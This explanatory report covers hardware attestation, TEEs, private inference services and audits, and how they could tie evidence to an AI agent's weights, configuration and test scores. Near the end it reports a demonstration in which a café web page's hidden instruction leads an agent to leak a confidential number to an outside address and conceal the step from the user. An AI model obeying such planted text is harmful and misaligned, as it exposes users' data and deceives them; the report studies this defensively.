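# Linking Hardware Attestation to Evidence About an AI Agent's Behaviour

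## What attestation is and which links an agent needs

In computer security, attestation is a signed statement about the state of a system that someone elsewhere can check. Before a laptop connects to a company network, it can send such a statement about its firmware and operating system, and the network can refuse the connection if that software is unknown or altered. Engineers also use attestation for routers, login devices and cloud servers. Several groups now want to extend it to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that gives them tools, memory and permission to act.

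The word "attestation" is also used more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines it as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and cites a governance software company whose customers use attestations to document approved uses of a model. Such a document may be backed only by a manager's signature. Hardware attestation is stricter, because the signature comes from a key inside a chip and covers a digest of the software that the machine loaded.

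Suppose a shop buys an agent to handle refunds, and the seller reports that the agent passed a safety test by never paying out on a forged receipt in 500 trials. The shop wants to know whether the agent now answering over the network is the one that took the test. Since then, the seller could have put in a cheaper model, rewritten the instructions or added a tool. Asking the seller does not help much. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk by Bursell, the director of an industry consortium, gives a similar example. If you ask a colleague to run your program in a protected environment because you don't trust him, you can't rely on his assurance that he has done so.

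### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or several hundred gigabytes of model weights. Changing a single bit of the input gives a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same output. Two large files can therefore be compared by comparing their hashes, and a hash taken for this purpose is called a measurement.

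Not every hash function still has these properties. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) guide to attesting routers and switches, warns against hardware that supports only the older SHA-1. Attackers can produce SHA-1 collisions, and if someone makes a malicious component with the same hash as the genuine one, attestation cannot detect the swap. SHA-256 has so far resisted such attacks.

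A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the message is unaltered and came from the holder. To show whose key it is, a second party signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a given device. The second party's key may have its own certificate, and so on up to a root key that the person checking already holds. For a router, the chain of certificates runs from one containing the serial number up to the manufacturer's root. For a server processor, the root key belongs to a company such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. Everyone who relies on the chain assumes that the company guarded its root key and placed signing keys only in genuine chips.

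### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads a boot loader, the boot loader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the applications. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to a protected component, typically a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor with a small set of registers. Software cannot write to these registers directly. It can only extend them, an operation that TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* gives as

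new value = HASH(old value ‖ HASH(data))

where ‖ joins two strings end to end. The register ends up with one short value that depends on every measurement since the machine was last reset, and on their order.

If an attacker replaces the boot loader, the firmware hashes the altered loader and extends the register with that hash before the loader runs. The attacker's code can then add further measurements, but none will produce the value that the genuine loader would have given. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then measures the altered loader again. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore require that there be no way to reset the registers without re-entering the code that takes the first measurement.

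The machine keeps an event log alongside the registers, listing each component and its hash. The log doesn't need its own signature, because a remote checker can repeat the calculation over its entries and compare the result with the register, and the two will differ if any entry has been edited. To authenticate the register values, the TPM issues a quote, which combines them with a random number from the checker and is signed with a private key that never leaves the chip. The checker then checks the signature, the random number, that the log agrees with the register, and that the logged hashes match the values of approved software. For firmware, one expected register value may be enough, but operating systems load components in an unpredictable order, so the checker usually has to examine their log entry by entry.

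Measured boot has limits that carry over to everything built on it. Nothing beneath the code that takes the first measurement can measure that code, so everyone has to assume that it is correct. That code is one of the system's roots of trust. Measured boot also does not stop bad software from running. Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design*, the documentation of a firmware project for Arm processors, states that the process only records which code was present and does not authenticate it. The record also covers only the moment of loading. Fedorkow and colleagues aim to assure an administrator that software was authentic and unmodified "when the device started", and they leave the continuous attestation of running processes to other researchers. That may be enough for a router, but an agent can run for weeks and rewrite its own memory, so a hash taken at startup describes less and less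 of it over time.

### Who checks, and when

The terms for the parties come from another IETF document, RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The attester is the system under examination. It produces evidence, a set of claims such as measurements. A verifier appraises the evidence under a policy and issues a result, which a relying party uses to decide whether to go ahead. The verifier needs help from two more parties. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved components should have.

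For the refund agent, the seller's server is the attester, the shop is the relying party, and the chip maker is the endorser. Whoever built the software image supplies the reference values, and the verifier might be an independent service or a program on the shop's own computer. The architecture allows one organisation to fill several roles, which is convenient but also a weakness, because if the seller operates the server, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier, the shop is again relying on the seller's word.

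Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the "background-check" model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, who sends it to a verifier and receives the result. In the "passport" model, the attester obtains a result from the verifier beforehand and shows it to anyone who asks. The passport model seems to suit evaluation scores, because many customers will want the same score. The background-check model is better suited to checking whether a particular machine is running approved software right now.

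Birkholz and colleagues' account of layering is the part most relevant to agents. Once a layer of software has been measured, it can measure the layer above. A kernel, they note, could measure an application and add another set of claims to the evidence. Normally no layer makes claims about itself, so an agent that hashed its own instructions and reported the result would break this pattern, unless a lower layer had first measured the code that does the hashing.

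A signature does not expire by itself, so the seller could save a good quote on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and present Monday's quote to every later customer. To prevent such a replay, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once, and the chip signs the nonce together with the measurements. A saved quote fails the check because it does not contain the new nonce. A signed timestamp would be an alternative, but many protected environments have no clock of their own and would have to get the time from the host machine, which is not trusted.

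A nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The measured values can be much older, and the system can change immediately after it replies. An evaluation that ran in March cannot contain a nonce that a customer chose in June, so the nonce can establish freshness only for the machine now answering. The customer has to link that machine to the old result in some other way.

### Trusted execution environments and the data field

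A TPM can show what a machine loaded, but it does not stop the machine's operator from reading or altering memory later. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to keep the operator from reading or altering its memory, and it can attest to its contents. Typically the processor encrypts the area's memory and decrypts it only on the chip. Some TEEs hold a single program. Others, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole virtual machine with its operating system, which makes them more practical for running a large model and the software around it. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization both protect whole virtual machines.

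TDX changes who has to be trusted. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), who studied TDX from outside Intel, describe a threat model in which the host platform is untrustworthy or adversarial. Intel says TDX lets customers use the cloud without having to trust its firmware, software, devices or operators, and protects against "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks". That does not cover every attack, but everything below assumes that nobody has broken the chip's protection.

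The hardware issues an attestation report when software inside a TEE requests one. The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for TDX reports, has separate fields for the measurement of Intel's TDX module, the measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, and the registers that software extends as it starts. These registers work like a TPM's. Their contents differ by platform, so a verifier needs to know the platform's convention to interpret a register value. Enclaive's vendor documentation, *Attestation Report*, lists the kernel, its boot parameters and the initial file system under the second register, while Phala's *attestation fields* lists the kernel's parameters and initial file system under the third.

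Agent-level attestation depends on one more part of the report, a field for data that the software inside the TEE can choose freely. In TDX this field holds 64 bytes, and the hardware signs them along with the measurements. Phala lists public keys, nonces and application state as common contents. A single hash fits in the field and can cover a list of any length. A program in the TEE could hash the model's weights, the agent's instructions and the customer's nonce, list the three resulting values, hash the list and place the result in the field. The customer receives the list separately, hashes it and compares the result with the field. Putting the hash of one item into the signed statement about another is called binding, and afterwards nobody can replace either item without being detected.

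The chip's signature proves that software inside this particular TEE supplied the bytes in this field, but the chip does not check those bytes. A badly or dishonestly written program could put the hash of one model in the field and load another. The verifier therefore has to identify the program from the report's other measurements and rely on someone's review of its source code to know that it hashes the weights it loads. On this point, the shop then has to trust the program and whoever reviewed it instead of the operator.

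### Seven links from chip to conduct

A chain of evidence would need seven links to answer the shop's question. Three of them, the chip, the operating system and the network endpoint, make up infrastructure attestation, which private inference services already offer. The other four belong to agent-level attestation.

| Link | What to measure | Who or what measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | Hashes and versions of the firmware, under a key that the maker certifies | The chip and its first boot code |
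| Operating system and software image | Kernel, boot settings, file system, installed programs | Firmware and boot loader, each before starting the next stage |
| Network endpoint | The public key that the server uses for encrypted connections | Software in the TEE, through the data field |
| Model weights | The weight files | The program that loads them |
| Agent configuration | System prompt, tools, permissions, memory, sampling settings, surrounding code | The program that assembles the agent, again after each change |
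| Evaluation result | Test set, evaluation harness, weights, configuration and score | The harness, in a TEE during the test |
| Recorded actions | Each tool call with its inputs and results, in order | The software through which the calls pass |

Attestation must also be linked to the network endpoint, because without that link the rest of the evidence can be valid but concern the wrong machine. Fedorkow and colleagues describe a compromised device that has its own genuine identity but answers a challenge with a quote from another, healthy device. For routers, their remedy is for the manufacturer to put the same serial number in the certificates for the identity key and the quoting key. In a TEE, the software generates the connection's key pair inside the protected area and binds the public key's hash to the report. A customer's program then checks that hash against the key the server presents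 when the connection opens.

Weights are the easiest agent-level item to measure because they are fixed files. Configuration is much harder. Measuring settings as well as code is an old idea, and TPM registers conventionally come in pairs, one for executable code and one for its configuration. Phala already extends a register with the hash of an application's Docker Compose file, which lists the application's containers and how to start them. That hash covers a system prompt written into the file, but not a prompt the application later fetches from a database or a note the agent has saved to its own memory.

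*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists persistent memory and delegation among the capabilities that set agents apart from chatbots. Agents hand subtasks and credentials to other agents, and people rarely verify the trust relationships in these chains cryptographically. If the refund agent passes the inspection of receipts to a second agent, the second agent's weights, configuration and machine must be measured too, or the attestation chain ends at the hand-over.

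An evaluation result is different because it reports on an operation, so a hash of the result alone, such as the number 500, would be useless. The statement has to name the test, the harness that ran it, and the exact weights and configuration used, and show that these inputs produced this output. This is called property attestation. Fedorkow and colleagues already include "compliance to test suites" and assurance evaluations in their general definition of attestation, although the procedure they specify covers only device identity and the software that a device loads.

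An event log can also record an agent's actions. If the software that relays tool calls extends a register with each call, nobody can later delete an entry without causing a mismatch between the log and the register. As with measured boot, this protects only what reached the log. If the agent can reach the network without going through the relay, the log will not include the actions it takes that way.

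### When two statements join

These links come from different machines at different times. Two statements are connected only if the same hash appears in both; signatures alone are not enough. Suppose the refund agent's seller provides the following table, in which each column was signed in a TEE and has a valid signature. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Item | Statement from the test in March | Statement from the server in June |
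|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Agent configuration | b204 | 91bb |
| Evaluation harness and test set | 55d9 | none |
| Score | 500 of 500 forged receipts refused | none |
| Connection's public key | none | e610 |
| Customer's nonce | none | 08af |

The weights in the two statements match, so the shop is talking to a server that loaded the same model as the one in the test, but the configurations differ, so the score belongs to a different agent from the one answering. Even if both statements carried the label "Refund Agent 2.1", that would not show that the agents are the same, because the seller can attach the label to anything.

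The shop cannot tell from the hashes how serious the mismatch is. The seller may have corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt, or given the agent a tool that pays refunds without a receipt. Either edit would produce a completely different hash from b204. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. The seller can either disclose both configurations, so that the shop can hash them itself and read what changed, or rerun the test on 91bb.

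The same rule applies to training. Bursell proposes to run training in a TEE, sign a hash of the data and the training model, and embed the resulting certificate in the system that answers questions, so that users can trace answers back to the data. For that to work, the certificate must also contain the hash of the trained weights, because a certificate that covers only the inputs could be attached to any model. The answering system must then report the same hash for the weights it loaded.

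If the configurations had matched, the shop would know it was dealing with the agent from the test. It would still have to judge whether 500 forged receipts make a good test and whether it wants this agent handling its money. A model trained to leak customers' data also has a hash, and a TEE will sign that hash like any other. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and Fedorkow and colleagues leave the device's owner to determine whether attested software is right for the job.

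## Private inference services that attest hardware, operating system and network

A user of an ordinary cloud model has to let the provider read their prompts, because the model cannot work on encrypted text. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for serving language models in standard TEEs, describes who could misuse this access. A provider with its own data centre controls the hardware and software, so it can read everything. If the provider rents a virtual machine, the cloud company can also examine that machine's memory. Private inference services use attestation to prevent both from reading prompts. Their aim is privacy, but they have had to build the chip, operating system and network links that evidence about an agent would rest on.

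### One request to Apple's servers

Apple introduced such a service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in 2024. iPhones, iPads and Macs use it for tasks too demanding for the model on the device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical overview from that year, describes servers that use Apple's own chips and run a cut-down operating system derived from iOS and macOS.

When a user asks for a summary of a long email thread, the phone assembles a request from the prompt, the name of the model and some settings. To find a server without revealing who is asking, it gives Apple's load balancer only a single-use credential and the information needed for routing. Apple signs the credential without seeing it, using a blind signature, so it cannot later connect the credential to a user. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address.

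The load balancer replies with a small set of servers that are probably free. The phone checks each server's certificate, which covers keys rooted in the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside the chip. It also compares the server's attested measurements with a public log of PCC software releases. The phone encrypts the request with a payload key, then encrypts that key separately to the public key of each server that passed both checks. Load balancers and gateways forward the request but have no key that can decrypt it.

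According to Apple, nobody can copy or extract the server's decryption keys from the Secure Enclave. The server deletes the user's data after returning the answer. The Secure Enclave also generates new random keys for the data volume at every restart and does not save the old ones, so anything the software wrote to disk by mistake becomes unreadable.

Measured boot records code only when it loads, so Apple restricts what can run afterwards. Each server accepts only code from a list that Apple has signed for that server, and the list cannot change while the server is running. Apple also left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. As long as these restrictions hold, the startup measurement still accurately describes the code.

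Apple's threat model includes an attacker with physical access who can defeat some of the chip's protections, and a server compromised this way might still report the right measurements. Because phones encrypt each request to only a small set of servers, the attacker could decrypt only a small share of requests. The load balancer has no information about who sent a request, so the attacker cannot use it to steer one person's requests to that server.

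### What the public log adds

PCC's log of releases is a transparency log, a public record that Apple can add entries to but cannot remove entries from unnoticed. Operators usually build such logs as a tree of hashes, with a single short value that depends on every entry. Anyone who kept an earlier value can check that the current log still contains every entry the log had then. Apple logs the measurements of all code that runs on PCC and publishes the corresponding binaries. With the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a researcher can check the log's consistency, download a release, boot it on a Mac and run demonstration models on it.

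Without the public log, Apple could sign a special release that copies prompts and install it on a few servers, and phones would accept it as genuine Apple software. Phones refuse any release missing from the log, so Apple would have to record the special release there, leaving lasting evidence.

The log does not prevent Apple from adding a bad release. Apple has up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, or less if an update comes out sooner. Until then, a phone may send its prompt to software that no outsider has been able to inspect. The log still acts as a deterrent because researchers can find the fault after the software is published. They must search mostly binaries, because Apple has promised source code for only some of the security-critical parts.

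An operator could also keep two logs and show one to phones and the other to researchers. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a split view. To detect it, readers have to compare the logs they are shown or rely on independent witnesses to do so.

A larger problem is that Apple fills nearly every role. It designs the chip, certifies the keys, signs the software, maintains the log and writes the program on the phone that checks all this. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, concludes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. In principle, Apple could certify a key held outside any PCC server, and phones would accept it. Apple has an outside observer monitor the inspection of new servers, which makes this harder to do secretly, but users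 still depend on Apple's honesty.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the Google Cloud machines are for the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and "agentic tool-use". They have Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe Titan as the root of trust for the boot process and say that Google and Apple built an open-source software stack for the host.

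With more companies involved, Apple could avoid relying on a single signing key. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation now has at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a thief who stole one vendor's key could not forge all the evidence. Apple also maintains an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet to protect against supply-chain tampering. It keeps the attested keys in their own confidential virtual machine, apart from the software that handles data from outside.

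Apple uses TDX to keep out the host's software, but it also measures and publishes the firmware and the host operating system, because someone with privileged access outside the virtual machine might use side channels (indirect signals such as timing) to learn what happens inside. Apple runs such a service at scale, and its position is more cautious than the usual case for confidential computing.

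Apple still approves every piece of PCC software, and its devices reject any other software, so the second root of trust reduces the dependence on chip makers but not on Apple. The rollout was a preview through the summer of 2026, and Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over that period. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the servers with Apple's own chips continue to run in parallel, and that Apple planned to publish an updated PCC Security Guide later in the year.

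### Keys that only an attested machine can obtain

Apple began by running its own models on its own servers. A developer that rents hardware must also protect its model weights from the hardware's owner. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out a design to protect both user data and model weights. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. The design assumes that the model's owner, the user who supplies data, and the provider of the machines do not trust one another.

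The program inside the TEE is a generic loader. It decrypts the weights and the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer. The user's side resembles PCC, in that the client obtains the attestation report, validates it, and encrypts the prompt to a public key that the report contains. For the weights, the model's owner keeps a decryption key in a key management service, which releases it as follows:

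1. The loader sends the service an attestation report that contains a temporary public key.
2. The service checks the report's signature and measurements.
3. If they are acceptable, the service encrypts the weights' key to the temporary public key and returns it.
4. The loader recovers the weights' key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

Someone who steals the encrypted weights from storage or intercepts the service's reply cannot read either. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the same arrangement for companies that run another developer's model on their own machines. Key release can also support a claim about identity. If every usable copy of the weights is encrypted, and the service gives the key only to one approved loader, then any machine that answers with those weights must have passed attestation. But most developers will have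 unencrypted copies left over from training, so the first condition is rarely met unless they destroy those copies or train inside a TEE.

Everything then depends on who can change the release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service.

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | It often has built-in support for checking TEEs | Whoever takes over the owner's cloud account, or the cloud company itself, can edit the policy and decrypt the weights |
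| A server that the model's owner controls | A stolen cloud account is no longer enough | The owner must build the service, secure its network connection and validate attestation reports correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected area | The owner must still build it, and some TEEs have no persistent storage for keys |

The policy also has to stop accepting old software. If it still accepts a loader with a known flaw, an attacker can start that loader, present its genuine attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. For the same reason, clients have to remove the measurements of old software from their lists of acceptable measurements.

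The measurement identifies a binary, but reviewers read source code, so they also need evidence that the binary was compiled from that source. Whoever compiles the loader could add a function that copies prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, where each party compiles the same source and should get an identical binary. Without such a build, reviewers would have to analyse the binary or rely on someone who has.

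Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the version the company was working on, which is less strict than the joint design. An API server decrypts each prompt, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again, and the loader then decrypts it for the accelerator. A TPM attests to the loader's virtual machine. Anthropic thought the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were too immature, so for the time being it planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

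The two companies also differ in where the evidence is checked. In PCC, the user's own device checks it and will not encrypt data to unknown software. In Anthropic's version, a keyserver checks the evidence, so users have to rely on whoever runs the keyserver. Anthropic mentions independently managed keyservers as a possibility, which would give users a check that Anthropic does not control.

In June 2025, Anthropic described this work as early and did not commit to a product. In late 2026, Shiina and colleagues still listed it as under way, along with an effort at OpenAI, but counted Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as an existing service. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

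### Bringing in the GPU

Large models run on GPUs or similar accelerators, which a TEE on the main processor does not automatically include. Prompts and weights have to cross a connection that the host controls. The GPU also has its own memory, and its debugging functions could expose the contents.

Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, therefore have their own TEE. Before the confidential virtual machine sends any data, it requests an attestation from the GPU and checks that the device is genuine and running in its confidential mode. The two then set up an encrypted session. The virtual machine encrypts each piece of data and places it in a shared memory buffer, from which the GPU fetches it and decrypts it in private memory. The output returns the same way. The host can access the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a variant in which only the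 GPU can decrypt the user's data, so the main processor only passes ciphertext along and needs no TEE.

For accelerators without these features, the hardware or hypervisor can allow only the TEE to reach the device. Data travels to the device unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not airtight. Anthropic's own loader uses a similar approach.

A remote client may never see the GPU's evidence. In Shiina and colleagues' system, a program inside the confidential virtual machine verifies the GPU, and vLLM, the software that runs the model, starts only if the check succeeds. The virtual machine's measurement covers the checking program, so a client that recognises the measurement and trusts the program can conclude that the GPU passed. If the program had a bug that let it accept a GPU in debugging mode, the client's own verification would still succeed.

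It is less clear how far this assurance extends to models that need several GPUs. The GPUs exchange intermediate results computed from the user's prompt, and someone with access to an unencrypted link between them could read those results. The client would therefore need assurance about each GPU and the links between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and exclude these links from their design. Shiina and colleagues ran their tests on one H100 with Qwen3-32B, whose 32 billion parameters need about 64 GB of memory at two bytes each. A model with a trillion parameters would need about thirty times as much at the same precision, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that today's largest models have up to a few trillion.

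PCC on Google Cloud probably comes closest to that scale. NVIDIA confirms that the service uses Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, in their confidential mode. But neither Apple nor Google said in their June announcements how many GPUs serve one request or how they protect the links between them. The published evidence supports attested inference on a single GPU. A client using a frontier model spread over many GPUs should ask the provider which devices the attestation covers.

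### Which machine ends the connection

NVIDIA's architecture does not protect the network between applications, and NVIDIA tells developers to set up secure channels themselves. They usually use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind https addresses. A TLS certificate connects a public key to a name such as the seller's domain, but it contains no information about the software that uses the key. A compromised server can still present a valid certificate, as Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) note in *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*, a draft for an IETF working group. Many services also end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, which then handles the users' requests in plaintext.

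Sending an attestation report over such a connection does not help much. Suppose the seller of the shop's refund agent has one genuine TEE and one ordinary server that records everything. The shop connects to the recording server and sends it a nonce. The recording server opens its own connection to the TEE, forwards the nonce, and returns the TEE's report to the shop. The report passes the shop's checks because the signature is valid, the nonce is the shop's own, and the measurements are correct, so the shop sends its customers' receipts to the recording server.

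Binding the connection's key to the report prevents this relay, provided that the TEE never exports its private key. The recording server fails the check because it has a different key and cannot use the TEE's.

Mihalcea and colleagues also ask for the evidence to be bound to the individual connection. One method puts the attestation into the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys, and aborts the connection if verification fails. The other leaves the handshake unchanged. Once the connection is open, each side derives a value from the connection's secrets, and the TEE includes that value in its evidence. The recording server has two connections with different values, so evidence made for one is useless on the other. This method works with existing TLS software, but the application must not send any data until it has checked the evidence.

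PCC avoids the problem by encrypting the message itself to the attested key. Only the attested server can open what the phone sends, so it doesn't matter who delivered the attestation. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype, with an H100 and an AMD processor, that does something similar for a whole chat session. The client and the TEE agree on their own secret inside an ordinary https connection. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service in which Intel's attestation service confirms that the evidence is authentic and that the encryption key is bound to it. Intel is independent of Cohere, but on Intel hardware it both vouches for the chip and judges the evidence.

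Even with correct binding, an attacker can redirect a client to a different genuine machine that runs the same approved software. All the hashes match, but the machine may be in a building where the attacker can tamper with it. To prevent this, Mihalcea and colleagues want the evidence to include the identifier that the infrastructure provider assigned to the machine, so that the client can tell whether it has reached the intended one.

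The draft treats AI agents separately, noting that an agent's model, tools and prompt template can change without any change to the software image, so evidence from the start of a connection soon goes out of date. In one example, a remote service demands fresh evidence from an agent before authorising a high-privilege action. The shop's payment company could do this before every large refund, over the existing connection. The new evidence would reveal a changed prompt only if something beneath the agent had measured the prompt. The draft's proposals are still a list of requirements, which the working group has not yet turned into a protocol.

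### When agent and model have different owners

In the services above, one company is responsible for the software that handles the prompt. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which one company's agent uses another company's model on the same machine. The user trusts the agent's company but not the model's. The two companies do not trust each other, and nobody trusts the cloud provider.

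If each component runs in its own confidential virtual machine, the user can verify the agent's attestation and the agent can verify the model's, but neither attestation limits where the measured code sends data later. A virtual machine shares some memory with the host for networking and storage, and the model's software could leak the prompt through it. To rule that out, someone would have to review all the software in both machines, including proprietary code that the companies may not want to show. If the agent writes and runs its own code, that code can't be reviewed in advance.

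Al Sadi and colleagues' system, MICA, restricts the channels between components instead. Each component has a policy that specifies which other components it may share memory with and whether it may communicate with the host. Firmware beneath the virtual machines admits a component to the group only if the policies are compatible, and then enforces them. A policy can also limit how a component's partners use their own channels, so the agent's company could require the model to communicate only with the agent. A single group attestation covers all the components and their policies, so the user can verify that the model's machine has no permitted channel through which the prompt could leak, whatever the model's code does.

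MICA's prototype runs on Arm's confidential virtual machines and needs no new hardware. It adds 7% to the code that everyone has to trust and 2–4% to the boot time. Group attestation takes 246 milliseconds for two components and 598 for three. All components must be on the same host, and MICA does not block leaks through timing. Users still have to assume that each component does what its maker advertises, and MICA gives no assurance that the model's answers are good.

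Strict confinement does not suit an agent that has to search the web or contact a bank. Shiina and colleagues' system, CORDE, lets the agent send out information derived from a user's data, but only after a ledger has stored the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason. The user can read these entries later. The agent and its model run in one confidential virtual machine, and the ledger service runs in separate TEEs.

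The agent's machine and the ledger attest to each other, but a measurement cannot distinguish between two running copies of the same program. The provider could run two ledgers with the same approved software, write to one and show the user the other, and both would pass attestation. To prevent this, each ledger generates a key pair inside the TEE and uses the public key as its identity. Before sending data, the user checks the measurement of the agent's machine and confirms that the machine reports the expected ledger measurement and public key. The ledger also holds the key that decrypts stored conversations, and releases it only to machines that have the approved measurement and are tied to that ledger.

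CORDE's attestation also covers the model's files, in addition to the hardware and operating system. Its software image contains the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration files, and the loader checks the downloaded files against them. A user who accepts the image's measurement can therefore tell which weights the model uses, provided the loader works as reviewed.

Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Recording every disclosure raised the average time per task by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 tool requests received on the outside matched a ledger entry. They ran the tasks only once in each configuration, with one model. The guarantee also depends on trusted components, including vLLM, that the automatic code checker did not examine.

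In a separate demonstration, they gave the agent an invented confidential reference number and told it not to send the number to any outside service. They then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to open a second address with the number in it and not to mention this step. The agent obeyed, and replied to the user with only the opening hours. The ledger recorded the second request, including the number, so the user could discover the leak afterwards. The attestation was valid throughout. It identified the software and weights that handled the number, but did not show that the model would follow a web page's instruction to leak it.

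## Attestable Audits and the link from a benchmark score to model weights

CORDE lets a user check which weights a server loaded, but a hash of the weights doesn't show how the model behaves. To learn that, the shop needs a test result and a way to know that the result belongs to those weights. An outside auditor could run the test, but the seller won't hand over the weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. The auditor won't hand over the questions either, because the seller could train the model on the answers and the test would lose its value. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that outside evaluations have to protect both the weights and the questions, and that current methods fall short, particularly in protecting the evaluator.

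*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2025) proposes loading the secret model and the secret test into a trusted execution environment (TEE), which runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of both. Every answer that a user later receives should also come with evidence that the audited model produced it.

### Preparing, auditing and serving

The auditor first agrees with a regulator on the audit code and the dataset, and shows them to nobody else. Each of the three steps then begins by starting a new enclave (Amazon's term for its TEE) from a public software image. The enclave generates a key pair and publishes an attestation containing the public key. Anyone uploading a file checks this attestation and encrypts the file so that only the enclave can decrypt it, as clients of private inference services do with their prompts.

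| Step | Who uploads what | What the enclave signs together | What enters the transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | The model's provider uploads the full model | Hashes of the full model and of the quantized model made from it | The signed pair of hashes |
| Audit | The provider uploads the quantized model; the auditor uploads the code and data | Hash of the quantized model, hash of the code and data, score | The score and the signed statement |
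| Serve | The provider uploads the full or the quantized model; the user sends a prompt | Hash of the served model, prompt, response, score | Nothing for each answer; the signed statement goes only to the user |

The preparation step quantizes the model because the enclave that runs the audit may not have enough memory for the full version. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which cuts the memory to roughly a quarter and changes the model's answers slightly. The enclave encrypts the quantized model and sends it back to the provider. Outsiders can learn from the log that the quantization code in the public image produced the quantized model from the full one, without seeing either model.

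During the audit, the enclave runs the model and the audit code in a sandbox, a restricted area from which they cannot tamper with the program that computes the hashes. The audit code runs next to the provider's weights, and the provider has never read it, so there needs to be a limit on how much it can send out. Schnabl and colleagues allow a single combined result. A score between 0 and 500 carries less than nine bits, so even thousands of such audits would reveal a negligible part of a multi-gigabyte model. Audit code that could return free text might copy out weights in encoded form, so the public image has to enforce the format of the result.

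The pseudocode for this step passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the signing function and publishes the score separately, but the main text treats the score as part of the signed statement. An implementation has to sign the score too. Otherwise, somebody could put a better score next to a genuine attestation and the signature would still verify.

Another enclave serves users. It downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own first attestation. When the provider uploads the model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in those attestations. Model weights are too large to put in the enclave's startup image, so the image's measurement does not cover them and software has to check them at runtime.

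### What the shop receives with each answer

If the shop's refund agent ran on such a service, each response would come with this statement:

statement = SIGN(image measurement ‖ HASH(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R)

Here M is the served model, p the prompt, x the response and R the audit score. R does not identify the test, so the shop has to look up the audit's attestation in the log to find the hash of the code and data that produced R. The shop still can't read the test, so it relies on the regulator's judgement that the questions were good.

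The statement can also be evidence against the audit. Suppose the model got a perfect score and then approved a forged receipt. The shop would have a signed record of the receipt, the approval and the score to show the regulator. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator has to prove in court, after an accident, that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

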